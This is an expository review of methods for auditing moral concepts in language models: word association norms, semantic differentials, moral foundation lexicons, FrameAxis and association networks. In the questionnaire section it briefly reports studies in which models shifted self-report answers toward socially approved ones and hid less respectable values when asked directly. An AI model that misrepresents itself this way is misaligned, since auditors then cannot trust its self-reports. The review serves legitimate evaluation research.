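# Using word association, semantic differential ratings and moral word lists to audit how language models represent moral concepts

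## The three word tests and the argument for using them on models

Psychologists have several ways of finding out what a word means to people beyond its dictionary definition. In a word association test, people see a word and give the first word that comes to mind. On a semantic differential, they rate the word on scales between opposites, such as good–bad or strong–weak. A moral lexicon is a list of words that experts or volunteers have scored for moral content. Researchers have recently begun to apply all three to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to compare the results with human norms, meaning the pooled answers of many people. They hope to use the comparison to audit models, because a model whose answers depart from the norms may represent a moral concept differently from the people who use it. However, it is difficult to infer from different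 answers that a model has different values.

### One word, three instruments

Ivanchenko and Kolegaeva (2024), in *The Concept of betrayal in the consciousness of the English*, asked 776 native English speakers in London, aged 18 to 25, for their first response to the word *betrayal*. Forty-five answered "cheating", 28 "affair", 25 "jail" and 15 "friend", while "crime" and "break of trust" had 18 each. In this method, *betrayal* is the cue and each answer is a response. The association strength of a response is its share of all responses to the cue, so "cheating" has a strength of 45/776, or about 0.06. A table of such counts for many cues is called a set of free-association norms, and the largest English set covers some 12,000 cues. Most of the answers to *betrayal* were rare, and some had more to do with history or the news than with ethics. Ten people named Benedict Arnold, the American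 general who changed sides in the War of Independence, and one answered "January 6", the date of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

In a semantic differential, raters place a word such as *betrayal* on a line that runs from bad to good. The middle means neutral, and marks on either side stand for slightly, quite, extremely and infinitely. Software turns the chosen point into a number. Raters also place the word on scales from powerless to powerful and from passive to active. Averaging over raters gives the word three coordinates, called evaluation, potency and activity (EPA). *Betrayal* would presumably be rated very bad on evaluation. Its potency is harder to guess, since people may think the act cowardly but its effects devastating. A related set of ratings uses valence (pleasantness), arousal (excitement) and dominance (sense of control).

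Evaluation is a broad dimension. The encyclopedia article *Affect Control Theory and Impression Formation* lists morality, beauty, usefulness and pleasantness among the reasons people approve or disapprove of something. *Betrayal* and *vomit* could therefore get equally bad scores for different reasons.

A moral lexicon is more explicit. Two recur in work on models, and *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses both. The Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0 (MFD 2.0) scores each of its 2,041 words on five moral concerns, with 1 for virtue, −1 for vice and 0 for no relation. *Betrayal* is the name of the vice opposed to loyalty, so it counts as −1 for loyalty. The extended version (eMFD), which draws on a crowd of annotators, allows any value between −1 and 1. Neither lexicon records associations with *betrayal*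 such as *jail*, *affair* or *friend*.

### Moral Foundations Theory

The five concerns come from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed in the 2000s. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) traces the theory to Haidt's 2001 argument that people judge by intuitions that vary with person and culture, rather than by grand theories such as utilitarianism. The theory sorts these intuitions into care (against harm), fairness (against cheating), loyalty (against betrayal), authority (against subversion) and sanctity (against degradation). It gives each an evolutionary origin, tracing loyalty, for instance, to the shifting coalitions of tribal life and sanctity to disgust at contamination. Haidt's group calls care and fairness the individualizing foundations and the other three the binding ones. In their surveys,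 liberals put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weighed all five more equally.

The five foundations are not independent. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) gives figures for 1,282 Norwegian adults. Care and fairness scores correlated at 0.61, and the binding foundations correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations between the two groups were lower, at 0.08 to 0.37. Mohammad Atari and colleagues proposed in 2023 to split fairness into equality and proportionality, but Xiang and colleagues kept the original five because the lexicons use them.

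### What a language model computes

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, called a token. A common short word is usually one token, and a rarer word is usually several. The model stores a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. Successive layers of the model turn the embeddings into further lists of numbers, called activations, which depend on context. The activations for *betrayal* therefore differ between a sentence about a marriage and one about a spy, even though its embedding is the same in both.

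Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text. They then train it further on requests paired with good answers, and often also on human judgments of which answer is better. This second stage, called instruction tuning, turns the text predictor into an assistant and affects which opinions the assistant will express.

Software produces an answer by drawing tokens one at a time from the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. If the model gives a token the score *z*, the token's probability is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose "cheating" scores two points above "friend" as a response to *betrayal*. "Cheating" is then about 7 times as likely as "friend" at *T* = 1, about 55 times as likely at *T* = 0.5, and less than 3 times as likely at *T* = 2. To compare a hundred answers from one model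 with the answers of a hundred people, researchers have to choose a temperature, and that choice alone can make the model look monotonous or imaginative.

### Why not simply ask?

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) is the standard way to ask people about their moral priorities. It has 30 scored items, six for each foundation. In one half, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong, and in the other they rate how much they agree with statements such as "It can never be right to kill a human being."

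Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave the MFQ to OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. They put each item to a model 50 times, took the majority answer, and added up the differences between the model's five scores and the averages of several human groups. One version of GPT-3 came closest to self-described conservatives in an anonymous internet sample, with a total difference of 1.23 points, against 1.48 for moderates and 4.03 for liberals. They then looked for prompts that would raise GPT-3's score on a single foundation, and used those prompts when asking it how much to give to charity. The average gift was $145 with a prompt about sacrificing oneself for one's country and $88 with one about not liking to cause harm.

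Abdulhai and colleagues took this as a sign that questionnaire scores correlate with behaviour. But the prompt changed both the score and the gift, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model's ordinary score predicts its ordinary behaviour. Both models are now outdated, but two problems the paper raised still apply. Filled-in questionnaires may have been part of the training data, and models tuned by reinforcement learning answered so confidently that the spread of their answers no longer resembled that of a human sample.

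Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, measured the leakage in 21 models. They gave each model the name of a questionnaire and an item number and asked for the wording. For the MFQ, the average similarity to the true text was 0.17, below the 0.30 that a generic description of the relevant foundation achieves. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about 97% of the requests and reproduced the few remaining items almost exactly.) When the team hid the key word of an item, GPT-5 restored it 81% of the time, compared with 35% for the average model. The models did far better at assigning items to foundations, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.95, where guessing would give 0.2. Han and colleagues count this as memorization too, but it may be reading comprehension, because an item about killing is obviously about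 harm. Either explanation poses much the same problem for an auditor, since the model can work out what the item is for.

Models' answers also depend on how the questions are presented. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models, nearly all of them instruction-tuned, the MFQ and two questionnaires on sexism and racism. Rephrasing the items changed most models' answers no more than it changed people's. Reversing the order of the answer options, which should make no difference, changed the models' answers much more. In the worst case, Qwen 2.5 7B on the sexism questionnaire, only 19% of the answers stayed the same. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested the MFQ in six languages and found that the language of the prompt also matters. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025)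 introduces a benchmark with separate scores for how steady a model's MFQ ratings are and how far a role-played persona shifts them.

Models' questionnaire answers can also be biased toward what is socially approved. Salecha (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, varied how many items of a personality questionnaire a model saw. When GPT-4 saw enough items to make the test recognisable, its answers shifted in the flattering direction by 1.20 human standard deviations. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, instructed nine models to answer once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. The gap was large on ordinary rating scales but shrank substantially when the models had to choose between two equally flattering statements. This gap measures how far instructions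 can move answers, not how much flattery the "honest" answers already contain. Both studies used personality items, so their figures should not be applied to moral items, though moral items are probably at least as susceptible.

Researchers still use questionnaires in 2026, but they make more modest claims from the results. *One Model, Many Morals* treats the MFQ as a complementary diagnostic and bases its main conclusions on models' decisions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a newer version, the MFQ-2, as one of three behavioural checks on measurements of a model's activations. Work by Okada and colleagues also suggests that better design can fix some of the questionnaires' faults.

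Xiang and colleagues propose word associations as an alternative to questionnaires. They argue that asking respondents to agree or disagree that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do all but determines the reply. Asking for the first three words that come to mind after *abortion* does not call for an opinion and has no approved answer. A review of the field, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), offers some support for indirect testing. In work it describes, models avoided professing less respectable values such as hedonism when questioned directly but revealed them in response to indirect prompts.

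Indirect tests can also appear in a model's training data. *GenPT* (2026) tested models that process both images and text on classical projective tests, in which people interpret ambiguous pictures, and found strong evidence that the pictures and their standard interpretations were in the training data. Association norms and moral lexicons are also public, so models may have trained on them too. This should mostly make a model look more human than it is, so it is more likely to hide differences between models and people than to create them. Prompt wording and instruction tuning can also affect the results, and their effects may not run in the same direction. An association test still needs a prompt, and Xiang and colleagues ran theirs on an instruction-tuned model.

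### Reliability and validity

Before psychologists interpret a test's scores, they check its reliability, the degree to which a repeated measurement gives the same result. For word associations, they usually split the responses to a cue at random into two halves, compute association strengths in each, and correlate them. Half the data gives a noisier estimate than all of it, so the Spearman–Brown formula corrects the correlation *r* to 2*r*/(1 + *r*). For example, a half-sample correlation of 0.60 becomes 0.75. High reliability can be uninformative for a language model, because close to temperature zero it returns the same words every time and its reliability is nearly perfect.

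Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. In the classic account of Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, which Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, apply to language models, a property such as loyalty gets its meaning from a web of relations to other properties and to things people can observe. Evidence for validity takes several forms:

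- **Convergent validity:** the score agrees with other measures of the same property or a closely related one.
- **Discriminant validity:** the score does not simply follow some different property. Authority is a hard case. *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026) points out that its typical words, such as *duty*, *tradition*, *riot* and *disobey*, also occur in talk about loyalty and in political talk with no moral content.
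- **Predictive validity:** the score forecasts something outside the test, above all behaviour. Jung and colleagues use the neighbouring term ecological validity for agreement between test scores and conduct in realistic tasks.

A test can do well on one of these and badly on another. In the data of Jung and colleagues, models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (a rank correlation of 0.47), much as theory and human studies suggest. But models with higher sexism scores tended to use less sexist language when they wrote reference letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on the questionnaire but repeatedly praised women's warmth in its letters. The team also compared the models' MFQ scores for the moral foundations with their advice on everyday dilemmas, and again found no useful agreement. The comparison covered only 16 models and one task per property,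 which is too few to establish that the true relation is negative but enough to show that we can't assume it is positive.

### The audit argument in five premises

Xiang and colleagues' work provides a test case for the argument. They collected associations to about 12,000 cues from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and spread moral scores from the lexicon's words through the resulting network. They did the same with human associations. In the model's network, *betrayal* was the most negative word, and it scored most strongly on the fairness foundation, not loyalty. In the human network, the most negative words were *disgusting*, *traitor* and *vomit*, and *betrayal* was not in the top ten. Xiang and colleagues warn that such differences could mean models work with a misaligned "moral map". An auditor needs five premises to get from the ranking to that conclusion.

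1. **Human norms capture moral meaning.** People's responses to a word have to carry their moral view of it, and not just the company it keeps in speech and in the news. "Cheating" and "crime" plausibly do so for *betrayal*. "Benedict Arnold" is less clear.

2. **The task gives repeatable results in a model.** *Betrayal* should stay near the top after fresh draws, at another reasonable temperature and under reworded instructions. Xiang and colleagues gave the model the instructions that the human participants had received. That makes for a fair comparison, but it cannot show that other instructions would produce the same network.

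3. **A difference from the norms concerns moral meaning, and not sampling, pleasantness or the choice of comparison group.** *Vomit* ranks high in the human network, and vomiting is unpleasant, not wicked. *Traitor* ranks second there, so people hardly seem indifferent to betrayal; they may only attach the feeling to the person where the model's network attaches it to the abstract noun. And students in London are one possible yardstick among many.

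4. **The result reflects the model's internal representation.** Zhang and Ma warn that people and models can give similar answers from differently organised concepts. The converse is possible too, if instruction tuning changes the words a model produces and leaves most of what it learned from text in place. Deciding the matter takes measurements of embeddings and activations.

5. **The result predicts behaviour.** A model with an odd network around *betrayal* should also treat betrayal oddly when it gives advice or judges a case. Xiang and colleagues leave this link to future work, and the record of the questionnaires is discouraging.

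How many of these an auditor needs depends on the claim. An auditor who only lists words on which a model's output differs from people's needs repeatable results. An auditor who claims that the model represents betrayal differently needs the first four. A developer who only wants a warning of bad advice could in principle do without the claim about internals, since a test may predict conduct before anyone understands why. The developer would then need strong evidence about behaviour.

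## Moral word lists and how they are scored

An auditor who compares a model with a moral lexicon treats the lexicon as a measure of human opinion and counts any mismatch against the model. This is fair only if the lexicon records what its words mean to people morally, which is the first premise of the audit argument. The three lexicons in common use come from quite different procedures, and they agree less than readers might expect from their shared name.

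### How the three lists came about

Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek introduced the original Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) in 2009. Using thesauruses and conversations with colleagues, they collected by hand words that seemed to express upholding or violating a foundation. They first used the list to compare Unitarian and Baptist sermons. *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media* counts 156 words and 168 stems in it, where a stem matches any word that begins with it. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives nearly 600 words, presumably because it counts the words that the stems match.

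Jeremy Frimer, working with Haidt, Graham and others, produced the much longer MFD 2.0. According to *Appraisal of the Fairness Moral Foundation Predicts the Language Use*, two members of the team selected moral words, and the team then computed how prototypical each word was. Nguyen and colleagues add that the team found more words by searching word embeddings for terms similar to the experts' choices. The team put each word into one of ten categories, a virtue and a vice for each foundation. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) gives the total as 2,014 words, but Xiang and colleagues' figure of 2,041 is probably right, because it fits the overlap percentages that Nguyen and colleagues calculated. The manuscript describing MFD 2.0 remains unpublished, but *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* prefers the list to the original for its broader coverage and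 greater empirical validity.

The developers of the extended dictionary, the eMFD (2021), objected to both lists. Experts who deliberate over isolated words, they argued, are a poor guide to the quick intuitions that Moral Foundations Theory is about. They therefore asked ordinary Americans to mark up newspaper articles:

1. They gathered articles from ten news outlets, from Breitbart to *The New York Times*, all from November 2016 to January 2017. They threw out any article that contained no word from the original MFD, so the old list still influenced what the crowd read.
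2. They recruited 854 people, of whom 557 finished the work. For each article, an annotator received one foundation at random and highlighted the passages that reflected it.
3. For each word and foundation, they divided the number of times annotators had highlighted the word by the number of times annotators looking for that foundation had seen it. The result is a probability between 0 and 1.
4. A program called VADER rated how positive or negative each highlighted passage sounded, from −1 to 1. The average over a word's passages became its sentiment score for that foundation.
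5. They dropped rare words, which left 3,270.

Every word in the eMFD has ten numbers, five probabilities and five sentiment scores, but nobody rated the words individually. Xiang and colleagues give the eMFD's range as −1 to 1, which only the sentiment scores have. If they used those scores, their measure of virtue is a program's sentiment score for the news text around each word.

Nguyen and colleagues found only 281 words common to the MFD and MFD 2.0, less than half of the older list. In the eMFD, 89.5% of the words appear in neither. The experts listed words that name moral matters, while the eMFD took its words from passages the crowd had highlighted as moral. It therefore includes many ordinary words, such as *bring* and *brought*, which have separate entries with different scores.

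### Scoring one sentence

In MFD 2.0, *kill* is a vice word for care and *enemy* is a vice word for loyalty. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) gives *enemy*, *treason* and *disloyal* as examples of loyalty vice words. The sentence "Do not kill the enemy" therefore scores one point for the vice of care, one for the vice of loyalty, and none for any virtue.

The eMFD software first removes very common words such as *do* and *the*, and standard lists of such words include *not*. It then looks up the ten numbers for each remaining word and averages them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2022) report in *A Moral- and Event- Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* that *kill* has a care probability of 0.40 and a care sentiment of −0.69. If *enemy* had a care probability of 0.20 (an invented figure), a sentence whose only remaining words were *kill* and *enemy* would have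 a care probability of 0.30.

The two lists score both words differently. In MFD 2.0, *kill* belongs entirely to care and counts as much as any other word on the list. In the eMFD, its weight for care is 0.40, because annotators looking for care or harm passed over it more often than they highlighted it. *Enemy* counts only toward loyalty in MFD 2.0 but can count toward all five foundations in the eMFD. Neither list's scores reflect that the sentence is a plea for mercy.

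Graded scores tend to differ little once they are averaged. Zhou and colleagues scored the sentences about 6,530 characters in 624 fairy tales, and the average probabilities for all five foundations fell between 0.086 and 0.111. Female characters scored 0.1109 on care and male characters 0.1090, a difference that was statistically significant only because there were thousands of characters. When they scored only the words for events, mostly verbs, the difference between female and male characters disappeared for every foundation except loyalty. An auditor who compares two models this way may well find differences just as small, and these may depend as much on which words were averaged as on the models.

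Longer texts also tend to contain more matches. In Reddit posts, Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between the number of words in a post and the number that matched the eMFD, compared with 0.72 for MFD 2.0 and 0.59 for the MFD. A raw count of eMFD matches is therefore little more than a word count. Dividing the count by text length removes this problem, and is necessary when comparing models whose responses differ in length.

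### What auditors do with the lists

The simplest way to use a moral word list is to count its words in a model's writing. *One Model, Many Morals* applies the eMFD, machine-translated where necessary, to both models' moral reasoning and the scenarios they reasoned about. Scoring the scenarios is a useful precaution because a response to a story about theft will contain words about theft. *Secret Keepers* (2024), which studies how language models affect the traces of personal traits in people's writing, uses MFD 2.0 for a similar purpose.

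A lexicon can also supply seed words, whose scores then spread through an association network. Xiang and colleagues used as seeds the 626 words that were both in MFD 2.0 and among their cues. Any mistake in a seed spreads too. Nguyen and colleagues point out that MFD 2.0 assigns *father* to authority and *mother* to care, which looks more like a stereotype than a moral judgment. Xiang and colleagues illustrate their method with the seed *mother*, whose score spreads through *birth* to *life*.

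The same team used the eMFD as an answer key. They set aside 277 words for tuning and compared their networks' predicted scores for the other 1,909 with the eMFD's. A list used this way must be more accurate than one used for counting words, because its scores determine which predictions count as correct. A noisy word count may still pick out broad differences between texts.

The fourth use is to define a direction in an embedding space that runs from vice to virtue. This method, called FrameAxis, can score words that are not in any lexicon.

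### FrameAxis and models' explanations

FrameAxis starts from the embeddings of a foundation's virtue words and vice words. The axis *A* for the foundation is the difference between their averages:

*A* = (average of virtue vectors) − (average of vice vectors)

The similarity of any word *w* to the axis is the cosine of the angle between them:

*s*(*A*, *w*) = (*A* · *w*) / (‖*A*‖ ‖*w*‖)

A value near 1 means that the word points toward virtue, and a value near −1 that it points toward vice. To score a text, FrameAxis compares each word's similarity with a baseline *B*, which is the average similarity in the whole collection of texts. The intensity *I* of the foundation is the average squared distance from the baseline, weighted by the frequency *f* of each word:

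*I* = Σ *f*(*w*) · (*s*(*A*, *w*) − *B*)² / Σ *f*(*w*)

Suppose the baseline is 0.05. A word with a similarity of 0.35 adds 0.30² = 0.09 to the sum, and so does a word with a similarity of −0.25, because squaring removes the sign of the difference. Praise of loyalty and talk of treachery can therefore produce the same intensity score, which measures how much a text concerns a foundation but not whether it concerns the virtue or the vice.

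Peter Kirgis applied the method to language models in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, released in November 2025. The study covered 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Each model was given 116 short vignettes in which somebody does something questionable, such as copying a classmate's exam answers or joking with competitors about his own company's bad year. The model rated how wrong the act was from 0 to 4 and could add a comment explaining the rating. For most models, Kirgis averaged ten independent answers to each vignette. For the xAI models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models, he averaged the three most likely ratings, weighted by their probabilities.

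A nationally representative sample of Americans had rated the same vignettes for an earlier study. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty (a sixth foundation proposed by the theory's proponents) more severely than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was widest for loyalty, especially in OpenAI's models. For almost all the developers, the ratings of larger and more capable models differed more from the human ratings than those of smaller models did.

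Kirgis then ran FrameAxis on the models' one-sentence justifications, using eMFD words to define the axes and an older 300-dimensional embedding, Word2Vec, for the vectors. The xAI models used less care and fairness language than the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, a pattern similar to the one in the ratings. The paper shows this result in a chart and gives no numbers for it.

The agreement between ratings and language is some evidence that both reflect the same tendency in the models. But it can't show that the models depart from human norms, because the American sample gave ratings but no justifications. The Word2Vec space is not the models' own, so the result concerns their wording, unlike probes that look for the foundations in a model's activations. The eMFD distinguishes virtue from vice only through its sentiment scores, so an axis built from it may partly measure pleasantness,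 whichever foundation it is supposed to represent.

### Topic and stance

A justification such as "This isn't disloyal, he is only being honest" would raise a model's loyalty score, although it means that loyalty is not at stake. Irony and words with several senses also produce misleading scores. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of *bully*, which MFD 2.0 lists without specifying whether it is the noun, the verb or the old-fashioned adjective for "excellent". They also found a 140-word Reddit post that counted as being about authority because it contained *refuse* once.

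Human readers also have to separate topic from stance. For *MFTCXplain*, Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025) had annotators label 3,000 tweets in four languages and highlight the shortest stretch of text that justified each label. The tweet "No one should suffer just because they're different" is labelled "harm", although its writer opposes harm. The team treats virtue and vice as separate categories because a tweet that condemns harm need not express care. Similarly, a model's output could contain many vice words because the model is callous or because it constantly warns people.

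The evidence that people who care more about a foundation use more of its words is patchy. In *Development and Validation of the Japanese Moral Foundations Dictionary*, Matsuo, Sasahara and colleagues (2018) asked Japanese participants to describe situations that followed or violated each foundation. Their dictionary sorted the descriptions correctly, but people's Moral Foundations Questionnaire scores correlated with their use of its words only for harm and fairness. *Secret Keepers* reports almost the reverse pattern with MFD 2.0, where the vice words for care and both lists for fairness did not correlate significantly with their foundations. *Appraisal of the Fairness Moral Foundation Predicts the Language Use*, a 2021 study of Japanese Twitter users, concludes that online language does reflect individual differences in moral concern, and its title singles out fairness. These studies used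 different lists, languages and kinds of text, so they don't refute one another. They do rule out inferring a person's moral priorities directly from word counts, and there is no reason to expect this to work better for a model.

The theory's website, on its *other materials* page, presents the MFD as a way to find the proportions of virtue and vice words in a body of text, which is a more modest purpose than judging a sentence or a speaker. The eMFD's developers tested their list on 1,985 articles that the annotators had not seen. Breitbart's articles leaned toward loyalty and authority and *The Huffington Post*'s toward care and fairness, as the theory predicts for conservatives and liberals. The scores also explained 2.9% of the variation in how often people shared articles on Facebook, which is very little but clearly more than the 0.8% for the MFD and 0.7% for MFD 2.0. The developers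 advise caution with very short texts and with texts unlike news, and a model's one-sentence justification is both. For short texts they recommend methods based on embeddings, which is a reason to prefer FrameAxis to plain counting.

Chatbots repeat certain phrasings, so errors from negation and irony are less likely to cancel out over thousands of their responses than over thousands of newspaper articles. If a model often declines requests by saying it doesn't want to hurt anyone, the word "hurt" will raise its count of vice words for care. A larger sample will make the score more precise without removing this bias.

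Nguyen and colleagues propose replacing the lists with a classifier. They trained a language model, Mformer, on 87,135 labelled tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments. It detected moral foundations more accurately than word counts did, without the bias about fathers and mothers. Asking a general-purpose chatbot to identify moral content worked less well, at least with the models of the time. Trager and colleagues found that models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B reached F1 scores of up to 0.836 in detecting hate speech but stayed below 0.35 in naming the moral categories.

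### Whether people sort morality into these categories

All three lists presuppose the five foundations. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, collects the standard criticisms of the theory behind them: that it centres on Europe and the United States, that its choice of foundations is arbitrary, and that some of the foundations reflect personality traits such as authoritarianism rather than morality. Haidt's group invited such challenges in 2009 by offering a prize to critics of the list who proposed the best candidates for new foundations. Malik, Youk and colleagues have since used the eMFD's annotation platform to build a lexicon based on a rival theory, morality as cooperation, which they describe in *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*.

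For an auditor, it matters more whether ordinary people organise moral concepts in this way. *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts* (Landy and Bartels, 2017) investigated this with a method from research on categories. People who learn that robins have some property think sparrows are more likely than geese to have it, which shows that they group robins with sparrows. Landy and Bartels asked similar questions about wrongdoing, such as how likely someone who pushes ahead in a long line is to drive past an injured man on an empty road.

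In the first study, 372 Americans made such estimates for violations of the five foundations and of liberty, all matched for wrongness. Care, fairness, loyalty and authority clustered together with bad manners, in a group Landy and Bartels named propriety. Purity (their term for sanctity) and liberty each stood apart. The theory instead groups authority with loyalty and purity, and care with fairness. The average estimate was 56% for authority and care, 55% for authority and loyalty, and only 38% for authority and purity.

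They then tested this taxonomy against one modelled on Moral Foundations Theory, using cases where the two made opposite predictions. In two studies with 100 participants each, 61% and 74% of choices favoured the new taxonomy. However, people may have rated purity violations as unlikely because such acts are rare, whoever commits them. The third study therefore measured how much learning of one violation raised the estimated likelihood of another above its ordinary level. The rise was 13.3 percentage points when both violations belonged to the same group in the new taxonomy, and 3.6 when they belonged to different groups. For the theory's groups, the figures were 11.6 and 5.3. Both taxonomies had some predictive value, and the new one fitted better for 62% of participants. In the last study it fitted better for 96%, but that study again used raw likelihoods, which don't account for how common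 each act is. The third study is therefore the fairer test, and it shows a modest advantage for the new taxonomy.

Landy and Bartels do not think their findings are a problem for Moral Foundations Theory as its proponents usually state it, because the theory concerns what people value and their experiments concern what people expect of others. Someone may care far more about fairness than about authority and still take a show of disrespect as a sign that a person breaks rules in general.

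The findings are a bigger problem for an audit that treats the foundations as a map of human concepts. Landy and Bartels' participants put the link between fairness and loyalty violations at 55%, higher than the 52% for fairness and care, which the theory places in the same group. So when *betrayal* scored most strongly on fairness in Llama's network, and not on loyalty, the model may have been linking disloyalty and cheating as people do, with only the lexicon keeping them strictly apart. The comparison is loose because the participants judged actions, not words. A score that confused loyalty with sanctity would be better evidence that a model's moral concepts are unusual.

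### An answer key made from text

Xiang and colleagues used the eMFD to test how well scores spread through each association network matched human moral judgments. One would expect the network of human associations to do better than Llama's. These are the correlations with the eMFD:

| Foundation | Human associations | Llama's associations |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Sanctity | 0.39 | 0.44 |
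| Fairness | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Loyalty | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| All | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Llama's network did better than the human network on four of the five foundations. Taken at face value, this result means that the model's associations reflect human morality slightly better than people's own associations do.

A likelier explanation, which Xiang and colleagues offer themselves, is the use of the eMFD as the answer key. A word's eMFD score depends on the news passages in which it appeared, and a language model learns its associations from text of this kind. If journalists often write *discrimination* near words about courts and rights, that affects both the word's eMFD entry and the model's associations with it. People draw on reading too, but also on direct experience, which doesn't help to predict how newspapers use a word. Scoring against the eMFD therefore rewards the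 model for resembling news text, and can penalise human answers for reflecting the experience that the comparison was supposed to detect.

The objection has limits, because people did the highlighting for the eMFD, so its probabilities reflect human judgment as well as word statistics. The gaps in the table are also small, and other features of the method could produce them, including a setting that the team tuned separately for each network. But the problem is worse if the key consists of the sentiment scores, because their signs come from VADER rather than from annotators. The seed words add to the problem because they come from MFD 2.0, whose makers expanded it with the help of a text embedding, so text statistics influence both the seed words and the key.

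The correlations are also low because the list used to seed the networks and the list used to score them disagree. When the eMFD's developers scored the same articles with both lists, the correlations between matching categories ranged from 0.16 for the vice of loyalty to 0.62 for the vice of care. Networks seeded from one list can hardly be expected to reproduce the other, and the lists' closer agreement on care probably helps explain why both networks did best on it.

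A better test would add a second key that does not come from text, such as people's moral ratings of single words. If the human network scored higher than the model's on that key but lower on the eMFD, the choice of key would explain the result. If the model's network did as well on both, Xiang and colleagues would have much stronger grounds for treating the two networks as equally good records of human moral judgment.

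## From free associations to moral scores

Free associations contain no moral ratings, so researchers combine them with a moral lexicon to give a cue such as *cigarette* a moral score. They either count how many of the responses to the cue appear in the lexicon, or spread the scores of lexicon words to the words that people associate with them. Both methods derive moral scores from answers that nobody meant as moral judgments, and how far to trust the scores depends on some easily overlooked choices.

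### Why associations might carry moral judgments

Moralization is psychologists' term for the process by which something morally neutral becomes a matter of right and wrong. Smoking is the standard example. Ramezani and Xu (2024), in *Moral association graph*, draw on studies that trace moralization to reasoning about harm and to emotion, especially disgust. Some people come to see eating meat as wrong because it involves killing animals, and some condemn smoking because it disgusts them. Word associations contain traces of both harm and disgust. For example, people given the cue *cigarette* respond with *death*, *unhealthy* and *disgusting*.

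Associations also seem to capture feelings about words better than text does. In *Predicting lexical norms*, Vankrunkelsven, Verheyen and colleagues (2018) predicted people's ratings of words from associations and from which words appear together in text, first in Dutch and then in English. The associations predicted the ratings better, especially for emotional properties. It is therefore plausible that associations also reflect moral judgments, although a strong feeling about a word, such as *vomit*, need not be a moral one.

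Most of this work uses the Small World of Words, a collection of word associations from about 90,000 native English speakers, half of them in the United States. A hundred people saw each of its roughly 12,000 cue words and gave up to three responses. To make a network, researchers link two words if people gave one in response to the other, and weight the link by the number of people who did so.

The same responses can produce very different networks. Xiang and colleagues kept only words that were themselves cues, which gave them 12,216 words and 963,043 links, or about 158 links per word. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) starts from the same collection but keeps any response found in WordNet, a large lexical database. Its human network has 24,308 words and 317,344 links, or about 26 per word. Moral scores can spread along many more links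 in the first network because of how the networks were built, not because of anyone's moral views.

### Scoring one cue at a time

Ramezani and Xu's method, the Moral Association Graph (MAG), looks only at the responses to a single cue. They took 1,705 moral words from the MFD 2.0 and calculated what share of the responses were on that list:

MAG(*c*) = (sum of *A*(*c*, *t*) over moral responses *t*) / (sum of *A*(*c*, *t*) over all responses *t*)

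*A*(*c*, *t*) is the number of people who gave the response *t* to the cue *c*, so the score is the combined association strength of the moral words. If *cigarette* had 100 responses and 12 of them were *bad*, *disgusting* or other listed words (an invented figure), its score would be 0.12. The score doesn't distinguish positive from negative words, so a cue that made people think of *kind* and *caring* just as often would also get 0.12. Ramezani and Xu repeated the calculation with each foundation's words to score the five foundations separately.

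They also wanted to know why people moralize a concept, and for this they built a small graph around each cue. Its points are the responses, and two responses are linked if the same person gave both. Someone who answers *wrong*, *smell* and *nausea* to *cigarette* therefore adds a triangle to the graph. A random walk then carries weight outward from the moral words:

*p*(*t*+1) = *βÃp*(*t*) + (1 − *β*)*m*

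In this formula, *p*(*t*) lists the weight of every response after *t* steps, and *Ã* holds the links, rescaled so that heavily connected words do not dominate. The list *m* gives each moral word a weight proportional to its links and gives every other word zero. At each step, a share 1 − *β* of the weight returns to the moral words, and Ramezani and Xu set *β* to 0.5. After enough steps the weights stop changing, and the responses with the most weight serve as an explanation. For *cigarette*, they include *cancer*, *unhealthy*, *dirty*, *stink* and *waste*.

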